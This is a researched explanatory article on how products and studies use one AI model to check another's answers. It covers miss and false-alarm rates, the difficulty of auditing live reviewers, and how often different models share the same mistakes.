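Microsoft released Critique as a preview for organisations in Frontier, its early-access program, and its help page still limited the feature to them in September 2026. Workers at those organisations need a paid Copilot licence, and an administrator must allow Anthropic's models. Microsoft has also replaced free Copilot's Deep Research with a tool for paying subscribers, according to *Microsoft keeps stripping features from free Copilot to push paid subscriptions* (Endicott, 2026).

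In April, Microsoft's public roadmap gave July 2026 as the date for Critique's general release. The entry, last updated on August 4, now gives December 2026 and lists Critique as "In development."

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of whether Critique runs by default. In its March notice to administrators, Microsoft wrote that drafts would go through Critique when the user left the model menu on "Auto", the default setting. It revised the notice on April 29, and its *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) states that the review runs when the user selects "Critique". In August, the help page *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* still described the review as automatic under "Auto". On the September help page, Microsoft tells users to choose Critique from the menu.

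A person still needs to check the report after the review. Berry (2026), writing for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, concludes in *Dual‑Model Researcher* that using two models may make first drafts more reliable, but expert review and source validation "remain essential". Berry also found that Researcher still lacked controls and reporting that large organisations need.

### Council, which shows two reports

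Researcher also has a mode called Council, or Model Council, in which GPT and Claude each research the same question and write a full report. A judging model then writes a short summary of where the reports agree, where they differ and what each contributes that the other doesn't. The user receives both reports and the summary.

Council doesn't have a model check a draft before delivery. It leaves the decision to the user, much as asking a second AI does, but saves the user from having to find the differences. If GPT's report placed the 1904 Games in Chicago and Claude's placed them in St. Louis, the summary should point out the conflict, and the user could follow the citations in each report. If both reports wrongly placed them in Chicago, the summary would list the error as a point of agreement. Critique would resolve the first case without telling the user there had been any doubt.

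Microsoft has published no test results for Council, but an outside experiment with a related design found little benefit over the best single model. In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) had three models answer the 100 DRACO tasks without web access. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, organised their claims into notes and then, in a separate call, wrote a single answer from those notes. The combined answers scored 6.2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's but only 0.47 points above the strongest contributor's, Claude Opus 5. The 95% interval for the 0.47-point difference ran from −0.69 to 1.61, so the true difference could be zero.

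Combining the answers also lost material. The final answer met 51.1% of the criteria that exactly one of the three answers had met. Microsoft's Council avoids this loss by keeping both reports whole, but the user then has two long reports to read.

### Checks that the user starts

Gemini, Google's consumer chatbot, had a "Double-check response" button, which Google's safety page described in March 2025 as "Built-in fact checking". Users pressed it after reading an answer, and Gemini coloured the answer's statements based on what Google Search found. According to Google's help page in May 2024, green meant the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange meant it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. Gemini left a statement uncoloured if there was too little information to evaluate it or if it wasn't meant as a fact.

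Google described the check of Gemini's statements as a search and did not name a second model as the reviewer. But some model or program must have compared the search results with the statements, because Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a guide to design examples, lists "Evaluating Gemini's statements" among the steps users saw on screen.

The colours were easy to misread. Orange, like a "not supported" label, covered both contradicted claims and those on which the search had found nothing. Green meant only that similar content existed, so pages about the original award to Chicago could have turned the false Olympic sentence green. The check also skipped code, tables and answers that drew on connected services.

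The larger limitation of Gemini's double-check was that users had to ask for it. They may press the button when they already doubt an answer, but they have little reason to when a false answer sounds confident. As an exception, the check could run automatically the first time a teenager asked Gemini a factual question, according to *How Google's Gemini Double-Check Tool Fights AI Hallucinations*, a December 2025 article on The Day After AI, a site that combines AI-generated reporting with human editing.

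Google may since have retired the button. In October 2026 the same help page had a new title, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*. It no longer mentioned double-checking and explained only how to find the sources and links that come with some answers. A list of links helps users who are willing to read them, but it doesn't mark any claim as right or wrong.

Arena, a website where people compare AI models, has tried a version that uses other models instead of a search. It described this feature, called Fact Checker, as an experiment in February 2026. After a model answers, the user can click "Verify Claims". Several other models then judge each factual claim, and the site highlights where they agree and disagree and shows a percentage for how likely each claim is to be accurate. The user can click a claim to see which models accepted it and why. The feature works only with text in Arena's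 one-to-one chat mode.

Of the five products, Arena's shows users the most about each verdict. They can see that four models accepted a claim and one rejected it, then read the dissenting model's reasons. The percentage is harder to interpret because Arena has published no test of its calibration. If the percentage depends mainly on how many models agree, it will be too high for any false claim that most of them accept.

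### Checks in customer service and health

DoorDash, the delivery company, has given the most detailed public account of a reviewer in a customer-service product. Its drivers, called Dashers, can ask questions of a chatbot that answers from the company's help articles. *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a reviewer that checks every answer before the Dasher sees it. DoorDash built the reviewer because the chatbot sometimes gave fluent answers that departed from the articles. The cause was often outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash that the model had learned from the public internet.

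The company first tried a more sophisticated reviewer, but it was too slow and expensive, so the company replaced it with a two-stage check. First, an inexpensive test measures how similar the answer is in meaning to segments of the relevant help articles. If the match is close, the answer passes. Otherwise, a language model checks whether the answer is grounded in the articles, consistent with the conversation and within company policy. If the answer fails, the system can try again or transfer the Dasher to a human agent.

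This arrangement saves money and reduces false alarms, but it misses more errors because the language model never checks wrong answers that pass the cheap test. An answer that copies an article's wording but drops the word "not" might well pass. Suppose the chatbot writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the cheap test flags 80 of the wrong ones and 270 of the 900 right ones. The language model misses 15% of the wrong answers it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the right ones. The table uses these invented figures to compare the cascade with using the language model on every answer.

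| | Language model alone | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the language model reads | 1,000 | 350 |
| Wrong answers that get through | 15 | 32 |
| Right answers flagged by mistake | 90 | 27 |

Jia and colleagues report that the system reduced hallucinations by 90% and severe compliance problems by 99%. The first figure would mean that the reviewer missed 10% of hallucinations only if people had counted them independently of the reviewer and nothing else in the chatbot had changed. Jia and colleagues don't explain how they counted. If they relied on the reviewer's own flags, the count would leave out every hallucination the reviewer missed. They also give no false alarm rate.

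In a later engineering post, DoorDash again reports a 90% fall in hallucinations, but attributes it to changes that engineers tested on simulated customer conversations. The two figures describe different work, and neither measures the effect of the reviewer alone.

DoorDash also has a separate "LLM Judge" that grades chat transcripts to find recurring problems, and a team of people who read a random sample of the transcripts. These checks happen too late to protect the Dasher in that conversation, but the company could use them to estimate the reviewer's miss rate, because any error a person finds in a delivered answer is one the reviewer let through.

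Amazon's Health AI is a consumer product that answers health questions, explains test results and can connect users to clinicians at One Medical, Amazon's primary-care company. Amazon says one agent talks to the patient, others handle particular tasks, and "auditor agents" review conversations in real time. The system can pass a case to a human clinician and is meant to do so if it is uncertain about a clinical recommendation.

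"In real time" could mean that an auditor approves each answer before the patient reads it, or that it follows the conversation and intervenes afterwards. In the second case, a patient could read a wrong statement about a drug interaction before the auditor intervenes. Amazon also doesn't specify whether the auditors look for factual errors, unsafe advice or both. Before launch, its clinical team tested Health AI on a wide range of artificial conversations, and the company required it to match or exceed clinicians on safety-critical decisions. Amazon gives no scores from those tests and no figures for the auditors.

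Unlike these products, most general chatbots rely on citations instead of a reviewer. The Day After AI notes that ChatGPT's search feature, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and Perplexity all link to sources in or beside their answers. Users have to check the answers themselves, and a linked source may not support the sentence next to it.

### What makers disclose about missed errors

None of the five makers has published a miss rate or a false alarm rate for its reviewer. Google, Arena and Amazon give no figures for how well their checks work. Microsoft's benchmark gains and DoorDash's 90% figure measure the whole system's output, so they can improve for reasons unrelated to catching errors.

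The companies may well have better figures than they publish. Gustavson told GeekWire that Microsoft continuously compares single models with pairs of models, and DoorDash's staff already read transcripts. To measure a miss rate, a company would take a random sample of drafts from before the review, have people identify the false claims, and calculate what share of them the reviewer passed. The same sample would give the false alarm rate. This checking is expensive because each long report may contain dozens of claims. A company also has little commercial reason to publish the result, since a miss rate of 30%, for example, would look bad to customers even if the product would let every error through without the reviewer.

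Any published figure would also need a date and the names of the models. Microsoft identifies the models in Critique only as GPT and Claude, and Gustavson doubts that the average user needs to know which version is running. But the version affects how many errors get through, because a new drafting model makes different mistakes and a new reviewer catches different ones. Microsoft's DRACO results date from March 2026 and may not apply to the pair of models a user gets today.

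Buyers also have difficulty telling whether a product uses a reviewer when its maker doesn't mention one. Cloud companies sell groundedness checks that developers can build into their own chatbots, and customers usually can't tell whether a chatbot has one.

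## How many errors does a reviewer miss?

In published tests, language models acting as reviewers have missed from under 1% to over 90% of errors, depending on the model, the task and where the errors came from. No maker of a live consumer product appears to have published a miss rate. To judge how far to trust the answers they receive, users would need to know both the miss rate and how often the primary model is wrong.

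Suppose a primary model drafts 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. The reviewer misses 40% of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the right ones, so it catches 60 errors, lets 40 through and raises 45 false alarms. If users see only the 895 unflagged answers, 4.5% of the answers they see are wrong, compared with 10% without the reviewer. The table shows results for the same reviewer paired with primary models that make fewer or more errors.

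| Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Errors stopped | Errors delivered | False alarms | Share of unflagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 8 | 49 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 400 | 240 | 160 | 30 | 22% |

With 20 wrong drafts, fewer than one in a hundred unflagged answers is wrong, so users would probably be happy with the product. The company might still be dissatisfied with the reviewer, which raises four false alarms for every error it stops. With 400 wrong drafts, most flags are correct and the reviewer stops far more errors, but a user who assumes unflagged answers are true will be wrong more than a fifth of the time.

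The effect is easiest to calculate in odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for each right one. Review multiplies the odds by the miss rate divided by the share of right answers that pass. Here that factor is 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42, regardless of the starting odds. A reviewer with these rates can therefore make a fairly reliable product more reliable, but it can't make an unreliable product safe to trust.

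In experiments, a reviewer's miss rate varies greatly with the kind of error, but this calculation treats it as fixed.

### Frontier mathematics

Mathematical proofs are good for measuring missed errors because experts can usually settle whether a step is valid. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) made one of the most careful measurements in *Hard2Verify*. They took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write proofs step by step. They kept 200 proofs with 1,860 steps. A team of 52 annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, graded every step and then reviewed the grades three times, which took more than 500 hours.

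Nobody planted the errors. A step counted as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient justification or relied on an earlier wrong step. By that standard, 780 steps were wrong, and 158 of the 200 proofs contained at least one. Pandit and colleagues then gave 29 models the problems and proofs to review, without the official solutions. The table shows four of these models, with whole-proof counts calculated from the published percentages.

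| Reviewer | Wrong steps missed | Right steps flagged | Wrong proofs passed | Right proofs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 6% | 10 of 158 | 6 of 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 12% | 15 of 158 | 8 of 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 2.5% | 65 of 158 | 1 of 42 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 2% | 126 of 158 | 1 of 42 |

The weaker reviewers failed by passing almost everything. GPT-4.1 rarely flagged a correct step, but only because it rarely flagged any step, so judging the four reviewers by false alarm rate alone would make it look like the best.

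GPT-5 missed 21% of wrong steps but only 6% of wrong proofs, because one flagged step was enough to reject a proof, even if the real mistake was elsewhere. When Pandit and colleagues separately asked GPT-5 for the first wrong step, it identified the right one in 63% of the flawed proofs. Mislocated errors could be acceptable in a product that blocks flawed answers, but a product that rewrites the flagged passage would often change the wrong part.

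Even with a 6% miss rate, 10 of the 46 proofs GPT-5 accepted (22%) were wrong. The share was this high because most of the proofs it reviewed were wrong, as in the last row of the first table.

More reasoning time helped OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, whose combined score for right and wrong steps rose from 61 at low reasoning effort to 75 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that several quick checks can't replace a slow one because checking a proof is sequential work.

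All of these models date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them as both primary models and reviewers. A current reviewer would probably miss fewer of these 780 wrong steps, but a current primary model wouldn't make the same mistakes. The figures are therefore better evidence of how reviewers fail than of how often a current pair would fail.

Reviewers also miss errors in easier mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, cites a test on MATH-500, a set of school-level competition problems. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. The review concludes that models tend to accept too much, but it notes an exception. In another test, which used artificially corrupted wrong answers, AceMath-7B-RM, a small model trained to score solutions, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right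 ones.

### Reports, citations and health answers

Most consumer answers contain factual claims rather than proofs. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports. The reviewer had to decide whether the wider scientific literature supported each sentence, regardless of the source the report cited. The paper reports precision and recall, which can be used to estimate miss rates.

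Huang and colleagues' best reviewer, built on GPT-5, searches for documents, summarises them and then looks in each one for the details that would settle the claim. It passed about a fifth of the unsupported sentences and flagged 8% of the supported ones. SAFE, an older method that judges claims from search snippets, also passed about a fifth of the unsupported sentences when run on GPT-4.1, but it flagged 59% of the supported ones, which would make it useless in most products. GPT-Researcher, a general research tool that the team adapted for checking, flagged only 1% of supported sentences but passed about three-quarters of unsupported ones, often because it accepted text on the same topic as support. Almost half of the unsupported sentences contained planted errors, so the rates might differ on a report's natural mistakes.

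The share of errors a reviewer misses also depends on how much text it judges at once. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in human-written reviews of scientific papers and asked models to find them. Given whole reviews, GPT-5.2 missed 11% of those with planted errors but flagged nearly three-quarters of the clean ones. Given single sentences, it missed 27% of those with errors and flagged about 16% of the clean ones. The task was hard for models because the reviews mix factual statements with criticism, and a harsh opinion can look like a false claim.

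Lin and colleagues also looked for natural errors, and found 20 in 1,161 real reviews. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B that they had trained on planted errors caught all 20, but its false alarm rate was 22.1%, or roughly 250 false alarms, more than 12 for each real error. Because there were only 20 errors, the result is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 83%.

A reviewer also misses errors when it can't access the source it needs to check them. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), models with search tools looked for errors in legal citations. All but the smallest found more than 80% of citations to cases that don't exist. No model could reliably detect wrong page numbers, because the page numbers of many cases are available only through the subscription databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. GPT-5 found more than 80% of misquotations and misdescribed rulings, and weaker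 models found around half.

The worst results come from tests on a mental health chatbot. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that GPT models acting as judges missed 90.7% of the hallucinations in its answers and 98.4% of those in a second dataset. The paper attributes the failure to a lack of field-specific guidance, not to model size. That is plausible, since the judge has to know what counts as a false statement in a supportive conversation, where much of the text is advice or sympathy.

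Reviewers also struggled with questions about images and documents. In *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a judging model did little better than guessing when it checked answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers passed, was 0.57, where guessing would give 0.50. Its miss rate and false alarm rate therefore add up to 86%, compared with 100% for guessing.

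*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that GPT-5 mini missed only 0.46% of the false answers in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. It marked 8.5% of the true answers as wrong, typically because they were hedged or incomplete. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so a recent model's training data may well include its questions. A company that quoted this miss rate would be reporting only how well its reviewer catches the easiest kind of error it will face.

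### Why fluent errors get through

A reviewer can catch an error by knowing or looking up the truth, or by noticing an inconsistency in the draft. A weak model might place the 1904 Olympics in Chicago in its first sentence and in St. Louis in its third. A reviewer could flag that contradiction without knowing where the Games were held. A stronger model that had learned the wrong city would say Chicago throughout, and might add a true detail about the city's lakefront. That draft is consistent, so the reviewer has to know or look up the host city to catch the error.

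In *Variation in Verification* (2025), each reviewer judged solutions from models of different strengths. Reviewers accepted most correct solutions regardless of which model wrote them, but caught fewer errors as the writing model became stronger. Weak models contradicted themselves more often. Strong models' wrong solutions were well organised and followed consistently from an early mistake, such as a forgotten case.

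Hard2Verify shows the same pattern. The three models that wrote proofs also served as reviewers, and all three caught errors most easily in the proofs by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at writing proofs. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it only for a single input. The human graders noticed the gap, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better small reviewers, passed the step without mentioning it.

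A company that replaces its primary model can't assume that the reviewer's miss rate will stay the same. In a hypothetical case, the new model reduces the number of wrong drafts per 1,000 from 100 to 50, but the remaining errors are harder to catch and the reviewer's miss rate rises from 40% to 70%. The number of errors that reach users then falls only from 40 to 35. The reviewer now stops 15 errors instead of 60 and still raises about 48 false alarms.

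Planted errors have a related weakness as test material. Whoever plants an error usually changes one detail in a correct text, and the surrounding text may still fit the original detail. Planted errors can also be cruder than natural ones. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), an automatic detector missed 1.1% of overt errors in financial text but about 46% of subtler ones, such as wrong magnitudes and unsupported implications. The comparison uses only 50 samples, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

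Benchmarks can also contain accidental clues. For *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) built a deliberately simple detector that only measures how similar texts are. It scored almost perfectly on widely used hallucination datasets because their construction had left traces in the wording. When the researchers controlled for such traces and tested 22 detection methods on 12 open models, most established methods did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were two methods trained to read a model's activations, but most buyers of a closed model can't use these methods. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers build these benchmarks, argues that a benchmark's construction determines both the errors a detector is tested on and the clues available to it.

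A reviewer that scores well on one test can score much lower on a harder one. Pandit and colleagues compared results on Hard2Verify with those on ProcessBench, an older test with easier problems and weaker writers. On the task of finding the first error, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model built to score individual steps, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. The comparison can't separate the effect of harder problems from that of stronger writers.

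*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a company should test a reviewer on errors made by the company's own primary model. A reviewer can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones that model tends to make. Planted errors are still useful, since Lin and colleagues' detector learned from them and then caught all 20 natural errors. But a miss rate measured on planted errors is more likely to be too low than too high.

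### Who checks the graders?

A measured miss rate also depends on the labels that mark answers as right or wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) rechecked a sample of answers from EVOUNA, a question-answering benchmark whose labels record whether an answer matches a reference. It estimates that about 30% of the sampled answers marked incorrect were factually correct. A perfect fact-checker would pass those answers and so appear to miss about 30% of errors.

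Human experts also miss errors. Huang and colleagues had specialists with PhD-level training check claims in their own fields. They hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest, and 120 of these contained planted errors. The specialists judged 60.8% of the 143 correctly, so they must have missed more than a quarter of the planted errors, even if they misjudged all 23 supported claims. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of comparing their verdicts with evidence from AI reviewers. Specialists who had been right usually kept their answer when the AI was wrong.

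*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) found something similar in summaries. Where Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini disagreed with the original human labels, new human judges often agreed with the model after seeing its reasons and the words it flagged. The judges agreed with each other 83% to 87% of the time. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites evidence that an assertive tone affects how many factual errors people perceive, so human labels may be least reliable on confidently worded mistakes.

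AI companies face this problem when they use a model to measure how often their products are wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a grading model with web access that looked for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT use. People independently assessed the claims the grader extracted and agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

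The 75% figure can't be converted into a miss rate. If 10 of 100 claims are wrong, a grader that passes all 100 agrees with a perfect human checker on 90 of them but misses all 10 errors. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the disagreements were claims that only the grader flagged and how many were claims that only the people flagged. Inspecting disagreements also can't reveal an error that both sides accepted, and people who see only the extracted claims can't notice a claim that the grader left out. OpenAI's inspection is still a good reason to think that the grader outperformed the people checking it.

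The same card describes another grader, built on OpenAI's o3, that lists an answer's claims and uses a browser to mark each as true, false or unsure. In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI does not compare this grader's judgments with those of humans.

More recent cards use a different test. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and measured how often the new model repeated that error or made any other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same test and warns that absolute error rates will probably be much higher than in ordinary use. Neither card's hallucination section reports how often the grader agreed with people. The test is useful for comparing models, but it uses only conversations in which a user noticed an error, so it probably leaves out errors that would fool both a user and a reviewer.

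Graders do much better with an answer key, which a live reviewer lacks. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people checked 400 short answers that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded against reference answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.97 between the model and one person, 0.93 between the model and the other, and 0.95 between the two people.

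### What it would take to measure a live product

A company can fairly easily measure how many of a reviewer's flags are false alarms, because staff can check the flagged answers. The misses are among the unflagged answers, which nobody labels. Users see those answers but complain only about errors they recognise, so few complaints could mean either few misses or misses that users can't detect.

To find the misses, people have to check a random sample of unflagged answers. Estimating the error rate *p* among those answers to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, requires a sample of about 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*². For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, that is about 3,000 answers, of which around 60 will be wrong. Halving the margin would quadruple the sample to about 12,000.

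This gives the error rate in what users read. To calculate the miss rate, the company also has to know how many errors the reviewer caught. Suppose the reviewer flags 8% of answers and a check shows that half of those flags are correct. It has then caught errors in 4% of all answers. It has missed errors in 2% of the unflagged 92%, or 1.84% of all answers. The miss rate is 1.84 / (4 + 1.84), or about 32%. With the half-point margin, it could be anywhere from 26% to 37%, so even 3,000 checks give only a moderately precise estimate.

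The labour needed for checking depends on the product. At ten minutes an answer, 3,000 checks take 500 hours, which a large company could easily pay for. Long research reports would take far longer to check. Huang and colleagues needed over 400 expert hours for a benchmark of 944 claims, or about 25 minutes a claim, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. The Hard2Verify annotators took an average of 90 minutes to grade each proof, before any review.

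Mistakes by the human checkers matter more in such an audit than in a benchmark, because few of the answers are wrong. If checkers wrongly reject 1% of correct answers, a true error rate of 2% will look like about 3%. A larger sample doesn't fix this. The company would need a second person to recheck every answer the first rejected, and some way of estimating how many errors both overlooked.

Testing a reviewer on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged answers can hide misses. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), a person labelled 101 claims, about half of which Gemini 3 Flash had flagged as unsupported. Of the 46 claims the person judged unsupported, Gemini 3 Flash had missed none and GPT-5.2 had missed one. Both models agreed well with the person on this sample, but it contained only about 50 claims that Gemini had passed, and finding no errors among 50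 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. If a reviewer flagged 100 of a product's 1,000 claims, a 6% error rate among the other 900 would mean 54 missed errors, more than a third of all the errors.

A company could also plant known errors in a copy of its traffic and count how many the reviewer catches. This is cheap and needs no expert labels, and a sudden drop in catches would be a sign that an update had damaged the reviewer. But it only measures the miss rate for planted errors, which has the weaknesses already described. Published benchmarks can't replace an audit either. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares hallucination detectors across many kinds of text, warns users not to treat its scores as evidence of reliability in deployment. It recommends testing on the actual task, with human review where mistakes could do serious harm.

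## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. On one leaderboard, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. This weakens a review, because a reviewer won't flag a falsehood it has also learned.

Most experiments on shared mistakes have each model answer or judge the same items separately. In a product, the reviewer reads the primary model's draft, which may make it more likely to notice a mistake or to accept one. The experiments therefore show how much models' errors overlap, but not how often a reviewer would miss an error.

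### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models give the same answer is the simplest way to compare them, but it reveals little about their mistakes, because accurate models agree mainly by being right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that are each right 90% of the time. Even if their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions. For two models that are each right half the time, the figure is only 25%.

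A better measure is the rate of identical wrong answers, meaning how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

Researchers also measure the correlation between two models' errors, marking each model's answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. A correlation of 0 means that the errors coincide only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that the models are wrong on exactly the same questions. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. By chance they would share about 10 errors, and with complete overlap they would share 100. If they share 46, which is 40% of the way from 10 to 100, the correlation is 0.4.

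Error correlation doesn't distinguish between identical and different wrong answers. If one model places the 1904 Olympics in Chicago and another places them in London, their shared failure raises the correlation, even though the second model would have a reason to flag the first one's draft. The rate of identical wrong answers counts this case as a disagreement, but it doesn't show how often both models are wrong. When models only judge whether a claim is true or false, they can be wrong in only one way, so all shared errors are identical.

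### The same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Stanford University's Helm leaderboard, which had answers from 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have given 33%. Among 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, the rate was 42%, compared with a random rate of 13%, which was lower because most questions had ten options. The rate was higher than random for 97.5% of model pairs on Helm and all pairs on Hugging Face.

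Kim and colleagues then estimated which features go with a higher rate of overlapping errors. Holding other features constant, the rate for two models from the same company was 2 points higher on Helm and 7 points higher on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more than company on Helm, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a rate about 13 points higher than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the rate for such a pair was 5 points higher.

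Shared errors also distort scores when one model grades another. One study showed this by using a strong model's answers as the answer key and comparing the resulting scores with the true ones. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right, all among the judge's 80. If the two give the same answer on 12 of the 20 questions that both get wrong, the judge passes 12 of the weaker model's 40 wrong answers and scores it at 72% instead of 60%.

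The real judges showed this pattern, inflating the scores of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company, and marking down stronger models for correct answers to questions the judges had got wrong. These judges only compared answers with their own, so a reviewer that searches for evidence might do better.

Goel and colleagues measured similarity in a different way, using the probability that each model gives to every option. Their measure starts with how often two models would choose the same option. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models that are equally accurate, and divides by the most that agreement could exceed this level:

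similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each give the right option an average probability of 80% on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.65. An observed agreement of 0.79 gives a similarity of about 0.4, whereas independent models would score 0.

Goel's team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made mistakes that were more alike. The trend appeared on two benchmarks, and in all 14 subjects of one of them, MMLU-Pro.

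In another test, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key, as a reviewer would. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for how accurate those models were.

### Tempting options and favourite letters

Both comparisons calculate chance as if all wrong options were equally attractive. But question writers try to make wrong options tempting, so two unrelated models could easily choose the same one. The excess over 33% on Helm therefore can't all count as evidence that the models are alike.

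Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use a stricter baseline. For each pair among 38 models, they use the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match. This accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others, but it also treats as expected any mistake that nearly all models make because of similar training. The baseline is therefore better for finding pairs that share more mistakes than usual than for measuring how much models' mistakes overlap in general.

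Models that favour the same answer letter on multiple-choice questions can also give matching wrong answers without sharing a false belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options and found such a preference among 24 models, but the result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Letter preference is therefore unlikely to explain much of the overlap in errors among strong models.

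*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared GPT and Claude models on graduate-level science questions. The two smaller Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, chose the same wrong options as GPT more often than each model's answer habits alone would predict. Ding describes the check as exploratory.

### How many independent votes?

With more than two models, researchers can express the overlap in their errors as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and the mean correlation between their errors was 0.391.

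Kohli uses a formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the mean error correlation:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For the nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128, so they count as about 2.2 judges with unrelated errors. They would have counted as nine if their errors had been unrelated (*r* = 0) and as one if they had always erred together (*r* = 1). Two judges with the same correlation as these count as about 1.4. Adding more soon adds little, because the result can never exceed 1 / *r*, or about 2.6 here.

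All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 pairs. That verdict was right 90.9% of the time and wrong on 29 pairs, or about one in eleven. Judges that erred independently would almost never all be wrong on the same pair. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than majority verdicts on the remaining pairs, which were right only 63.1% of the time.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found less overlap among ten judges that chose the better of two answers. The judges were five small open models, each with two prompts. Their mean error correlation was 0.21, so the ten counted as about 3.5 independent votes.

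Effective votes measure how independent a panel is, not how often it is right, so the ten small judges' higher number doesn't mean they were a better panel. They were right only 63% of the time on choices where guessing would be right 50% of the time, and errors made by guessing coincide only by chance. Hossain and colleagues also gave 400 of the choices to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 effective votes. Yet their majority verdict was right on 93% of the choices, compared with 60% for the ten small judges when ties counted as wrong.

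*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon project, used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported statements about details such as the product's colour.

| Study | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
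| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

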